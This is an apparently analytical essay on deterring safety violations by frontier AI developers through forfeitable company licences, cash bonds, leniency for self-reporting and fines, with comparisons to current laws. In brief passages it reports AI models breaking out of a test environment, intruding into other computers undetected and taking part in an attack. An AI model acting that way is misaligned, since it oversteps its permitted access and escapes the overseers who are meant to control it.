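*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. It found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that had reported themselves and committed to policing their own operations went on to comply better.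 Those companies may already have been trying to improve, so the policy may not explain all of the change. The 2008 result matters more for AI, because it suggests that companies report themselves when they think the regulator might otherwise catch them. If so, leniency would supplement audits but couldn't replace them.

Price-fixing cartels provide further evidence. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used an economic model to estimate that the policy raised the rate at which the department detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

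Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. An AI developer that skips a test by itself has no partner in another company to fear, but its employees could create the same pressure. If the regulator gives the lower penalty only to a company that reports before any whistleblower does, and pays the first whistleblower well, managers who are hiding a breach have to worry that one of their engineers has already reported it.

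The deadline for the lower penalty should be short, but the first report needn't be complete. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. A developer could send a brief notice within 72 hours, qualify for the lower penalty, and have a month to explain what had happened. It would lose the lower penalty if it left out something important that it already knew.

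## What fast model change does to the value of a licence

A stake deters a violation only if it still has value when the regulator takes it. AI developers replace their models so quickly that a licence to sell one model may be nearly worthless by the time anyone proves a breach. A licence for the whole company can last as long as the company does, though the licence may also lose value.

### How long a model lasts

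Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a single index of what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Some models overtook the leader by less than the margin of error, so counting only clear changes would lengthen several leads moderately.

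Models usually stay in service long after they lose the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days, but OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, and that the company expects to keep its newest models in service for at least a year. A model can therefore keep earning money after better ones appear, though presumably less as customers move to its successors.

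### A licence for one model

Suppose a developer needs a separate licence for each model. A new model brings in a rent of $300 million a month for its first two months, while it is among the best, and $100 million a month for the next ten (invented figures). Ignoring interest, the licence is worth $1.6 billion on the day of release, $600 million after six months and nothing after a year.

If the developer can gain $200 million by skipping the weapons test and has a 30% chance of losing the licence, its expected loss from immediate revocation is $480 million, which is enough to deter it. If revocation comes after six months, the expected loss is only $180 million, so skipping the test would pay.

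Six months from a violation to the loss of a licence would not be especially slow. One of the 2026 intrusions by Anthropic's models went undiscovered for at least 85 days, and a regulator would still have had to prove its case and hold a hearing.

A model licence also has little resale value, because nobody else can use it without the model's weights. If the licence is forfeited, the developer mainly loses its own earnings from that model, and it may recover some of them when customers switch to its next model.

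The threat of losing a model's licence is much stronger just after the model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5 84 days before Fable 5.1, so the government's 18-day interruption in June took up about a fifth of that time. The same interruption a year later would have cost Anthropic far less.

The law could let a regulator punish a breach involving an old model by withdrawing the licence for the current one. The penalty would then still matter after the developer replaced its models, but the separate licences would in effect have become a single licence for the company.

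### Licensing the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that safety rules should apply to large AI developers rather than to models with certain properties. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Most of their reasons also favour attaching a licence to the company rather than to each model, though they don't propose a forfeitable licence or take a position on how strict the rules should be.

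One reason is that it's hard to say when a new model begins. Developers adjust existing models, combine them and build software around them. If every adjustment needed a new licence, a developer would be applying constantly, but if only major changes did, it could alter a licensed model step by step until it was quite different from the one the regulator had approved. With a company licence, the regulator doesn't have to decide when a model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems.

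Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. A developer might have one model that is very good at carrying out plans but knows little about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that knows a lot about them. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone. A company licence can depend on how the developer handles these dangers.

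Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to drug making, because a developer has to keep monitoring and protecting a model after release. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, but a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. American law regulates banks largely as companies, while drug makers need approval for each drug.

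One objection is that a developer might split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. The reply, which seems right, is that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers that the rules don't cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies might then be inadequate, but they think it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. This is a serious gap for a forfeitable licence, because a developer outside the scheme would have no licence to lose.

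A company licence is also harder to revoke, because revoking it would stop all the company's products at once. This makes milder penalties, such as blocking new releases, more important.

### What is left when the regulator acts

Even a company licence can lose value quickly. Suppose the licence is worth $10 billion when the developer breaks a rule, and it loses half its value every year. If the regulator takes it six months later, it is worth about $7.1 billion. With a 30% chance of detection, the developer's expected loss is about $2.1 billion, compared with $3 billion if it had posted a $10 billion cash bond instead (ignoring interest).

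In general, if the value halves every *h* months and the regulator acts after *t* months, the basic condition becomes

*pF*/2^(*t*/*h*) ≥ *g*,

where *F* is the licence's value on the day of the breach. To match the bond in this example, the licence would have to be worth about $14.1 billion at the start.

| Time from breach to forfeiture | Value of the licence | Expected loss from the licence | Expected loss from the bond |
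|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 3 months | $8.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 6 months | $7.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $3 billion |
| 1 year | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $3 billion |

The developer has a reason to prolong the case, because it keeps collecting rents from the licence until the case is decided. The law could fix the penalty at the licence's value on the day of the breach and collect as a fine any value lost by the time the licence is forfeited, but this works only if the developer can still pay.

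### Open-weight and foreign substitutes

A licence earns its holder a rent only if customers can't get something nearly as good from a company that doesn't need one. Taxi medallions lost most of their value once passengers could book other cars by app. Open-weight models could do the same to AI licences, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough computers can run them.

Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they lagged by four months on average between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Its estimate for 2023 to October 2025 was three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

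*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Foreign models are a related problem, since a government can't easily license a developer abroad. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has varied between four and 14 months. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented chips. American companies have also made distillation (training a model to imitate a better one's answers) harder. On one widely used index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2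 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

The estimates of the current gap therefore range from about three months to nine, and the value of a licence depends heavily on the size of that gap. Suppose customers pay a licensed developer an extra $100 million a year for each month of its lead, and the discount rate is 10% (invented figures). The licence is worth $9 billion with a nine-month lead, but only $3 billion with a three-month one.

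Customers might also stop paying more for the leading models once cheaper ones are good enough for their work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, that can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. It describes a fear that AI models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for frontier developers' profit margins. Commoditisation would also leave little rent to support the price of a licence.

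Safety rules can reduce licensed developers' lead over unlicensed ones. If only licensed developers have to spend six weeks on tests before each release, a four-month lead shrinks by about a third. Export controls on chips have the opposite effect, so they may make a domestic licence more valuable.

Substitutes also give a developer another way to earn money after its licence is revoked. If the rules allow it to sell a service based on somebody else's open model, it loses only the difference between its old and new earnings. A regulator could require anyone hosting a powerful model in the country to hold a licence, whoever trained the model. This would cover most commercial use, but the regulator couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

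### Rules that fall behind

A licence also loses value when the rules no longer cover the systems that make money. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Models of this kind gain much of their ability by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

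Developers won't pay much for a licence if they can earn just as much from a model that falls below the threshold and doesn't need one. Mass-produced cars similarly reduced the value of specialised taxis.

Rules can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models pass a fixed computing threshold, and the regulator has to divide its attention among many more companies. It is also difficult to count how much computing a model used. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the limit.

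A threshold based on a company's spending needs revising less often, because the list of frontier developers changes more slowly than their models. But no set of safety tests will stay useful for long if the models keep changing, so the regulator will have to update the duties even if the threshold stays the same.

### Rules that keep changing

Frequent updates keep the rules relevant but make the licence depend on what the regulator does next. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *c* that a new rule ends the rents for good before that year's payment. With a yearly rent *R* and a discount rate *r*, the licence is worth

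(1 − *c*)*R*/(*r* + *c*).

For a rent of $500 million and a discount rate of 10%, this gives:

| Yearly chance that the rents end | Value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $3.2 billion |
| 10% | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | $1.3 billion |
| 40% | $0.6 billion |

A 10% yearly chance of a ruinous rule change therefore cuts the stake by more than half. New rules can also make a licence more valuable, for instance by making it harder for newcomers to qualify. But buyers who can't predict what the regulator will do will probably pay less for a licence. A licence holder also has more reason to lobby against a useful update if it would lower the licence's price.

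A cash bond doesn't have this weakness. If the government abolishes the rule that the bond secures, the developer simply gets its money back.

Updates to the rules also cause disputes about what they required at the time. Suppose a developer starts a six-week safety test on 1 March under the existing method, the regulator publishes a stricter one on 1 April, and the model goes on sale on 20 April. The developer believes it has complied, but the regulator may disagree. Such confusion makes wrongful forfeitures more likely, so the stake has to be larger to deter cheating.

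Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a partial solution. Each approved use of an AI system would get a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. The certificate would identify the version of the rules that the regulator applied and the evidence it considered, and nobody could alter this record without detection. The certificate would settle which version of the rules applied, but not what a vague phrase in them meant. The regulator could also revoke a certificate when the rules changed, so its holder could still lose it without having done anything wrong.

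A better compromise might be to update the duties on a fixed date each year, give developers three months' notice, and judge each test by the rules in force when it began. The regulator would also need an emergency power to deal with newly discovered dangers. A developer that had obeyed the old rules might have to pause its model when the regulator used this power, but it shouldn't forfeit anything.

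### When the licence becomes more valuable

A licence may also gain value over time, because AI is a growing business. If the rent grows by a fraction *n* every year and *n* is smaller than the discount rate, the licence is worth

*R*/(*r* − *n*).

With a first-year rent of $500 million and a discount rate of 10%, the licence is worth $5 billion if the rent stays flat, $10 billion if it grows by 5% a year and $25 billion if it grows by 8%.

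Growth also makes a delay in revoking the licence much less harmful. After one year, the $25 billion licence is worth $27 billion, or about $24.5 billion in today's money. A developer that loses it then has kept only one year's rent, and most of the licence's value comes from later years. Developers can replace their models quickly without reducing what they stand to lose, as long as the licence covers the new models.

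The leading developers may well be in this situation. Anthropic was reportedly valued at about $2 trillion, roughly 43 times its annualised revenue from a recent quarter, so investors were evidently paying for future growth. If Anthropic needed a company licence to sell its models, revocation could destroy much of that value, even if the licence itself couldn't be sold.

The gain from cheating may grow along with the licence's value, since releasing a model six weeks early is worth more in a larger market. If both double, the incentive to comply stays the same. A licence price based on expected growth is also fragile. If investors in the example cut their growth forecast from 8% to 5%, the licence immediately loses $15 billion in value, although the company is still growing. A regulator should therefore not rely on a high licence price during a boom, and might require a cash bond as well.

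### When one breakthrough outweighs the licence

Future rents don't restrain a company that no longer cares about them. Economists call this the last-period problem. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) considered two parties who keep a bargain only because each wants the other's future business. If they know which deal will be the last, each has a reason to cheat on it. Because each expects the other to cheat then, neither gains from being honest in the deal before, and the whole arrangement can unravel.

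A saleable licence partly solves this problem, because a developer leaving the business can sell it, as a retiring taxi owner can sell a medallion. But the threat of losing the resale price, like the threat of losing a bond, won't deter a company that expects one breakthrough to be worth far more than all its later licensed business.

The idea that AI could produce such a breakthrough is old. Good (1965) suggested in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make. Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to build such a system might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

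Anthropic told investors in its fundraising documents that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023).

The prospect of a breakthrough outweighs the threat of losing a licence only if the developer believes that cheating noticeably improves its chance of being first, and that it could keep the gains if the regulator found out. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth $1 trillion, and a developer has a 20% chance of being first if it runs every test and a 21% chance if it skips them. Skipping the tests is worth an extra $10 billion on average, while a 10% chance of losing an existing $5 billion licence costs only $0.5 billion on average, so the developer cheats.

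The answer changes if the developer also needs the licence to sell the breakthrough system. An honest developer can then expect $200 billion (20% of $1 trillion). One that cheats has a 21% chance of being first and a 90% chance of keeping its licence, so it can expect only $189 billion. Unlike a licence for the current model, a company licence that covers future systems can therefore deter cheating even when the prize is enormous, because a developer that loses it can't sell the breakthrough system.

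This depends on the government still being able to stop the company after the breakthrough. The government probably could if the company needed customers, electricity and many chips, because these would keep the company within reach of the law. But it might be unwilling to if the new system were curing diseases or giving the country a military advantage. If the system made its owner more powerful than the government, the threat of losing a licence or bond would no longer constrain the company.

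Developers also have little reason so far to believe that one release will settle the race. In Epoch AI's data, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 and OpenAI regained it in December. By late 2026, Tom's Hardware described Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as the leading public model. No developer has yet moved too far ahead for the others to catch, contrary to the prediction in Anthropic's fundraising documents. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, and a system that automates AI research could still change the pattern.

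A mistaken belief can also weaken deterrence. If managers think a release will decide the whole competition, they may cheat even when outsiders can see that another developer will overtake them within weeks.

### When the company expects to fail

A licence is also worth less to owners who expect their company to fail. If they see a 40% chance each year of losing the business, keeping the $5 billion licence in the earlier example is worth only $0.6 billion to them. They may then gamble, as the owners of insolvent savings and loan associations did in the 1980s.

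If a healthier company would pay $5 billion for the licence and the owners have few debts, they do better by selling it than by gambling, so they still have a reason to follow the rules. If they owe $6 billion and have no other assets, the whole price goes to their creditors. A cash bond doesn't help in that case either, because the creditors would get the money when the regulator returned it.

Large losses alone don't put an AI developer in this position. Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion when it prepared to sell shares, but investors still valued it highly, so its owners had a lot to lose. The danger is greater when a developer can't raise more money and its next model is its last chance to recover. A regulator should inspect such a company more often, and could make its executives' bonuses depend on a clean record for several years, so that they still have something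 to lose personally.

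## Designs proposed and enacted for AI developers

Nobody appears to have proposed giving AI developers licences that they can sell and that a regulator can take away for breaking safety rules, or requiring them to post a bond that they would forfeit for such a breach. But several proposals and laws contain parts of these designs. For example, Christoph's tradable computing permits would have resale value, though Christoph doesn't rely on confiscating them. Most of the others involve permissions that a developer could lose but not sell.

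### Licences from a government

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing. It argued that voluntary certification would probably not be enough, and that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) also called for licences throughout a model's life.

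The campaign group ControlAI proposes a stricter system with three tiers of licence for models above certain computing thresholds. It would cover operators as well as developers, and the regulator would check safety before, during and after development. The regulator would also ban some abilities, including unauthorised replication, autonomous self-improvement and breaking out of a controlled environment.

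A ban on breakouts would also cover accidental ones. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, apparently without anyone at the company intending it. A regulator that revoked a licence for every breakout would punish accidents as harshly as deception, and would give developers less reason to look for breakouts in their records.

The United States has a looser arrangement. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the executive order of June 2026, which lets developers ask the government to assess an unreleased model's hacking abilities. Within weeks, the government had used this voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. A developer that refuses to cooperate may have more difficulty releasing its model, but no law sets the size of that penalty or defines what conduct incurs it.

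### Private regulators with licences of their own

In the regulatory markets that Clark and Hadfield propose, AI developers would buy regulation from private companies. The government would authorise these regulators to fine their clients or impose requirements on them. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that several regulators would compete in each field, and that each could keep its licence only by showing that its methods achieved outcomes set by the government.

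This puts the private regulator's licence at risk as well as the developer's money, but the regulator may have much less to lose than its client has to gain. Suppose the regulator earns $10 million a year in profit, so that its licence is worth $100 million at a 10% discount rate (invented figures). If ignoring a false test result carries a 20% chance of losing the licence, the regulator's expected loss is $20 million. The client gains $200 million from the false result, so it could easily make it worthwhile for the regulator to stay silent, for instance by promising years of extra business.

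How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which companies and regulators copy strategies that have been profitable. Paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies works badly, because companies adapt to how closely regulators check them, and regulators then have little reason to improve. It works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Even then, the government has to tolerate some unsafe companies if it wants to avoid most overregulation.

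Dean Ball proposes making private oversight of AI developers voluntary. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, a developer that chose to meet the standards of a licensed private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the developer broke the standards, the private body could withdraw its certificate, and the developer would lose that protection.

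That protection could be a substantial stake. If a developer expects to pay an average of $100 million a year for customers' misuse, permanent protection is worth $1 billion to it at a discount rate of 10%. Protection is worth less to a judgment-proof company, because it would never have paid most of the damages. While it lasts, protection also removes one reason to prevent misuse, so the scheme makes developers more careful only if the private standards do more to prevent misuse than the lawsuits would have.

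California has begun to build the auditing side of such a system. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. CIO Dive reports that the governor simultaneously signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An earlier version of SB 813 included procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's registration, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

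Investigators may find it expensive to be independent of AI developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

### An entry fee that an unsafe developer can't expect to recover

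The proposal closest to a forfeitable bond is a theoretical one. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can test a model's answers but can't look inside the model or the company. Every developer pays a fee *C* to enter the market. It then chooses a licence, which sets the highest price it may charge depending on how its model does in the regulator's tests. Let *π*(*Z*) be that price when the test results are *Z*. The regulator wants the average value of *π*(*Z*) to be

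- no more than *C* under every licence, if the model breaks the rule;
- more than *C* under at least one licence, if the model follows it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fee is $100 million and the licence lets a developer earn $160 million if its model passes and nothing if it fails. A developer with a safe model has a 90% chance of passing, so it can expect to earn $144 million and enters. A developer with an unsafe model has a 50% chance, so it can expect to earn only $80 million and stays away. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which model is safe, and it can tolerate tests that are sometimes wrong.

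Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if the failing results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of two failing models must also fail. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 70% of requests for help with weapons and more than 70% of requests for help with hacking. Model A refuses all the weapons requests but only half the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability will refuse 75% of both kinds and pass.

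The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest developer whose single model refuses 75% of both kinds. This problem affects the usual checklist of safety requirements, where failing any one item means failing the whole checklist. A regulator with access to the company's systems could instead require each model to pass separately.

Singh and colleagues also mention a version with penalties, in which an unsafe developer would expect to lose at least the amount of an initial credit tied to the fee. This is close to a performance bond. Like the other incentives here, it relies on developers responding to average gains and losses.

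### Licences that grow or shrink with results

*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes licences that change as people experience a model's effects. The licences are meant to produce a separating equilibrium, in which developers of safe and unsafe models make different choices, so the regulator can tell them apart. The paper also raises the concern that competition could weaken private regulators and cause a race to the bottom.

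The paper relies on a statistical method called testing by betting. A person who doubts a claim bets against it at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the person can't expect to make money, so a large profit is good evidence that the claim is false.

A regulator could run a simple licence of this kind, not necessarily the paper's own version, by assuming that a model harms someone in 2% of its sessions and then sampling sessions at random. Each harmless session raises the number of users the developer may serve by 1%, and each harmful one cuts it by 49%. If the true rate is 2%, the allowance stays the same on average, because 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1. After 500 sessions, a developer with two harmful ones could serve about 37 times as many users as at the start, while one with 20 could serve less than a thousandth as many. If applying costs money, a developer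 that knows its model is unsafe has little reason to apply.

Such a licence shrinks according to a formula, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether to punish a large employer. It suits frequent harms that users notice, such as bad financial advice. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, because a model could give thousands of harmless answers before one that led to a catastrophe.

### What governments can take under current laws

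As of December 2026, the laws and main bills covering frontier developers rely mostly on fines and orders to stop. None of the permissions they involve has resale value.

| Law or bill | Status | What a developer can lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | A court |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | A court |
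| New York's RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | Up to $1 million or $3 million a day, some computing power, or the right to deploy a model in the state | A court, or a state office for computing power |
| EU's AI Act | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or access to the EU market | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed to Congress | Permission to develop or deploy a model during an emergency | The commerce secretary, with review by a court |
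| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | Permission to deploy a model that poses a grave near-term risk | A federal judge |

New York's law looks most like a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration website in November.

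New York's RAISE Act doesn't let the state revoke the statement that a developer must file. A developer that files nothing faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty. Larger fines apply if the developer hides an incident, misleads the public about its safety measures or breaks its own safety framework. These larger fines were originally going to be ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

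The proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would go further, covering any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one without a public product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). State-licensed examiners would assess these companies, and a state office could limit the computing power they used for training and automated research if this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Such a limit would barely affect existing customers, but the office could impose it because of the risk alone, even on a company that had broken no rule.

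Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory, starts in 2027.

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer would lose its European sales of that model while the restriction lasted, but it could not have sold its market access to anyone else.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit. The largest developers would need continuing assessment by licensed verification organisations, according to BillTrack50. The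 commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The bill's future is uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict. The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, which could prevent a state from requiring a bond to secure those duties. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Trahan now favours letting states keep stricter rules, which would probably allow such a bond.

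### How large the fines are

PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0 could cost $90 million over 30 days. For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.14% of revenue. The table compares the maximum penalties for such a company with the $200 million it might gain by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early.

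| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $200 million violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0015% | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.005% | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation, 30 days | $90 million | 0.14% | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 0.46% | 67% |
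| EU's AI Act | $1.95 billion | 3% | About 10% |

If the chance of punishment were about 10%, only the EU's maximum penalty would deter the violation, and only if the Commission imposed nearly all of it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day may be enough to deter a company from selling a suspended model, because customers and rivals would quickly notice the sales.

Daily fines could become much larger if they ran from the day of the breach rather than its discovery. At $1 million a day, a false test result that stayed hidden for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, would bring a $2 billion fine. But the people who falsified the result might have left the company by then.

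### A complete design

One scheme could combine the parts that have worked best elsewhere (the figures here are invented). Every developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier models in three years would need a licence covering the whole company. The number of licences would be unlimited. No owner could sell the company without the regulator's approval.

Each developer would also post a cash bond of 4% of its yearly revenue or 4% of its yearly spending on AI, whichever was higher, so a rich company that hadn't sold anything yet would still have to post one. A company with revenue of $65 billion would post $2.6 billion. If tying up that money cost the company 5% a year after the interest it earned on the bond, the yearly cost would be $130 million, or 0.2% of its revenue.

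A developer that posted a bond would lose money only for breaches of duty that a regulator could prove. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks. Such standards would prevent a developer from protecting its bond by promising very little in its framework.

| Breach | Loss | Amount for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Late incident report | 0.05% of the bond a day, for up to 20 days | $1.3 million a day, up to $26 million |
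| Missing a required security measure | 5% | $130 million |
| Hiding an incident | 10% | $260 million |
| Deleting required records or refusing an auditor | 25% | $650 million |
| False test result | 50%, and no new releases until outsiders repeat the tests | $1.3 billion |
| False test result shortly before a sale, or a second one within five years | 100%, and revocation or a forced sale if the danger continues | $2.6 billion |

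The regulator would choose half of all major releases at random for a full audit, but only after the developer had filed its test results. A court would have to confirm any forfeiture above 5% of the bond. The developer would have to refill the bond within 60 days, and the forfeited money would go into the general budget.

### A report filed late

Suppose the company's staff discover that a model has entered someone else's computers, but they aren't sure who should report it and file four days late. The company loses $5.2 million, which is enough to make it fix its procedures but far too little to threaten the business.

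The daily charge needs its 20-day limit so that reporting late costs less than hiding an incident. If the company hid the incident and the regulator had a 20% chance of finding and punishing it, the expected loss would be 20% of $260 million, or $52 million. Without the limit, a charge of $1.3 million a day would reach that amount after 40 days, and a company that still hadn't reported would then do better to say nothing. With the limit, the charge never exceeds $26 million. The company might still prefer silence if it expected the news to drive away customers.

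### A concealed test failure

Suppose that a model fails its weapons test and the managers report that it passed, which gains the company $200 million. The regulator audits half of all releases. Audits uncover 60% of such deceptions, the regulator can prove 80% of those uncovered, and it imposes the penalty in 90% of the cases it proves. The company's chance of paying the penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22%. The penalty is half the bond, or $1.3 billion, so the expected loss is about $281 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain.

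For a release worth five times as much, the company would gain $1 billion by cheating, while its expected loss would be only $562 million even if the regulator could take the whole bond. If the regulator were certain to audit that release, the chance of punishment would double to 43%, and the expected loss would rise to $1.1 billion, more than the gain. The regulator should therefore audit the most important releases every time, keep auditing the others at random, and be able to take the whole bond when the gain is exceptionally large.

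The chief executive in the earlier example owns 2% of the company and expects a $10 million bonus. She might still cheat, because lying gains her $14 million. Her share of a $1.3 billion loss is $26 million, but with a 22% chance of punishment her expected loss is only $5.6 million. To deter her, the company would have to hold back about $39 million of her pay for several years and cancel it if the deception were discovered. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a company's filings, which would make it easier to prove who was responsible.

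### A breach found after the company is sold

Suppose the owners sell the company a few months after the false report, and a whistleblower exposes the report 18 months later. If the bond had passed to the buyer with the company, the buyer would lose the money and the sellers would keep the full price. Even a careful buyer might not discover a well-hidden breach before agreeing the price.

As a condition of approving the sale, the regulator could require the sellers to leave $2.6 billion of the price with an independent agent for two years. In the example, the sellers would then lose that money because of the whistleblower's disclosure. The buyer would post its own bond for later breaches, and the regulator could suspend the model regardless of who owned the company.

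Some breaches would come to light too late for the sellers to lose the money. If only half of the breaches that the regulator would eventually punish emerged within two years, the sellers' chance of losing it would fall to about 11%. The expected loss from forfeiting half the bond would then be $140 million, too little to deter a violation worth $200 million. Forfeiting all of it would raise the expected loss to $281 million, which is why the schedule sets that penalty for a false result shortly before a sale. The regulator could also audit the company's latest releases before approving the deal.

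Under New York's disclosure rule, the state would at least learn that a model had been sold, but it couldn't block the sale. No approval rule would cover shareholders who sold gradually on the stock exchange. They could still leave before bad news came out and avoid the losses, as could executives whose pay the company had not held back.

### Incumbents, prices and power

Brookings, a think tank, called licensing impractical and anti-competitive in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Established companies can usually satisfy a regulator more easily than newcomers can, and they may influence the rules. OpenAI's chief executive was among those who had called for a licensing agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework gave far more detail on overriding other laws than on measurement methods, thresholds or assessors.

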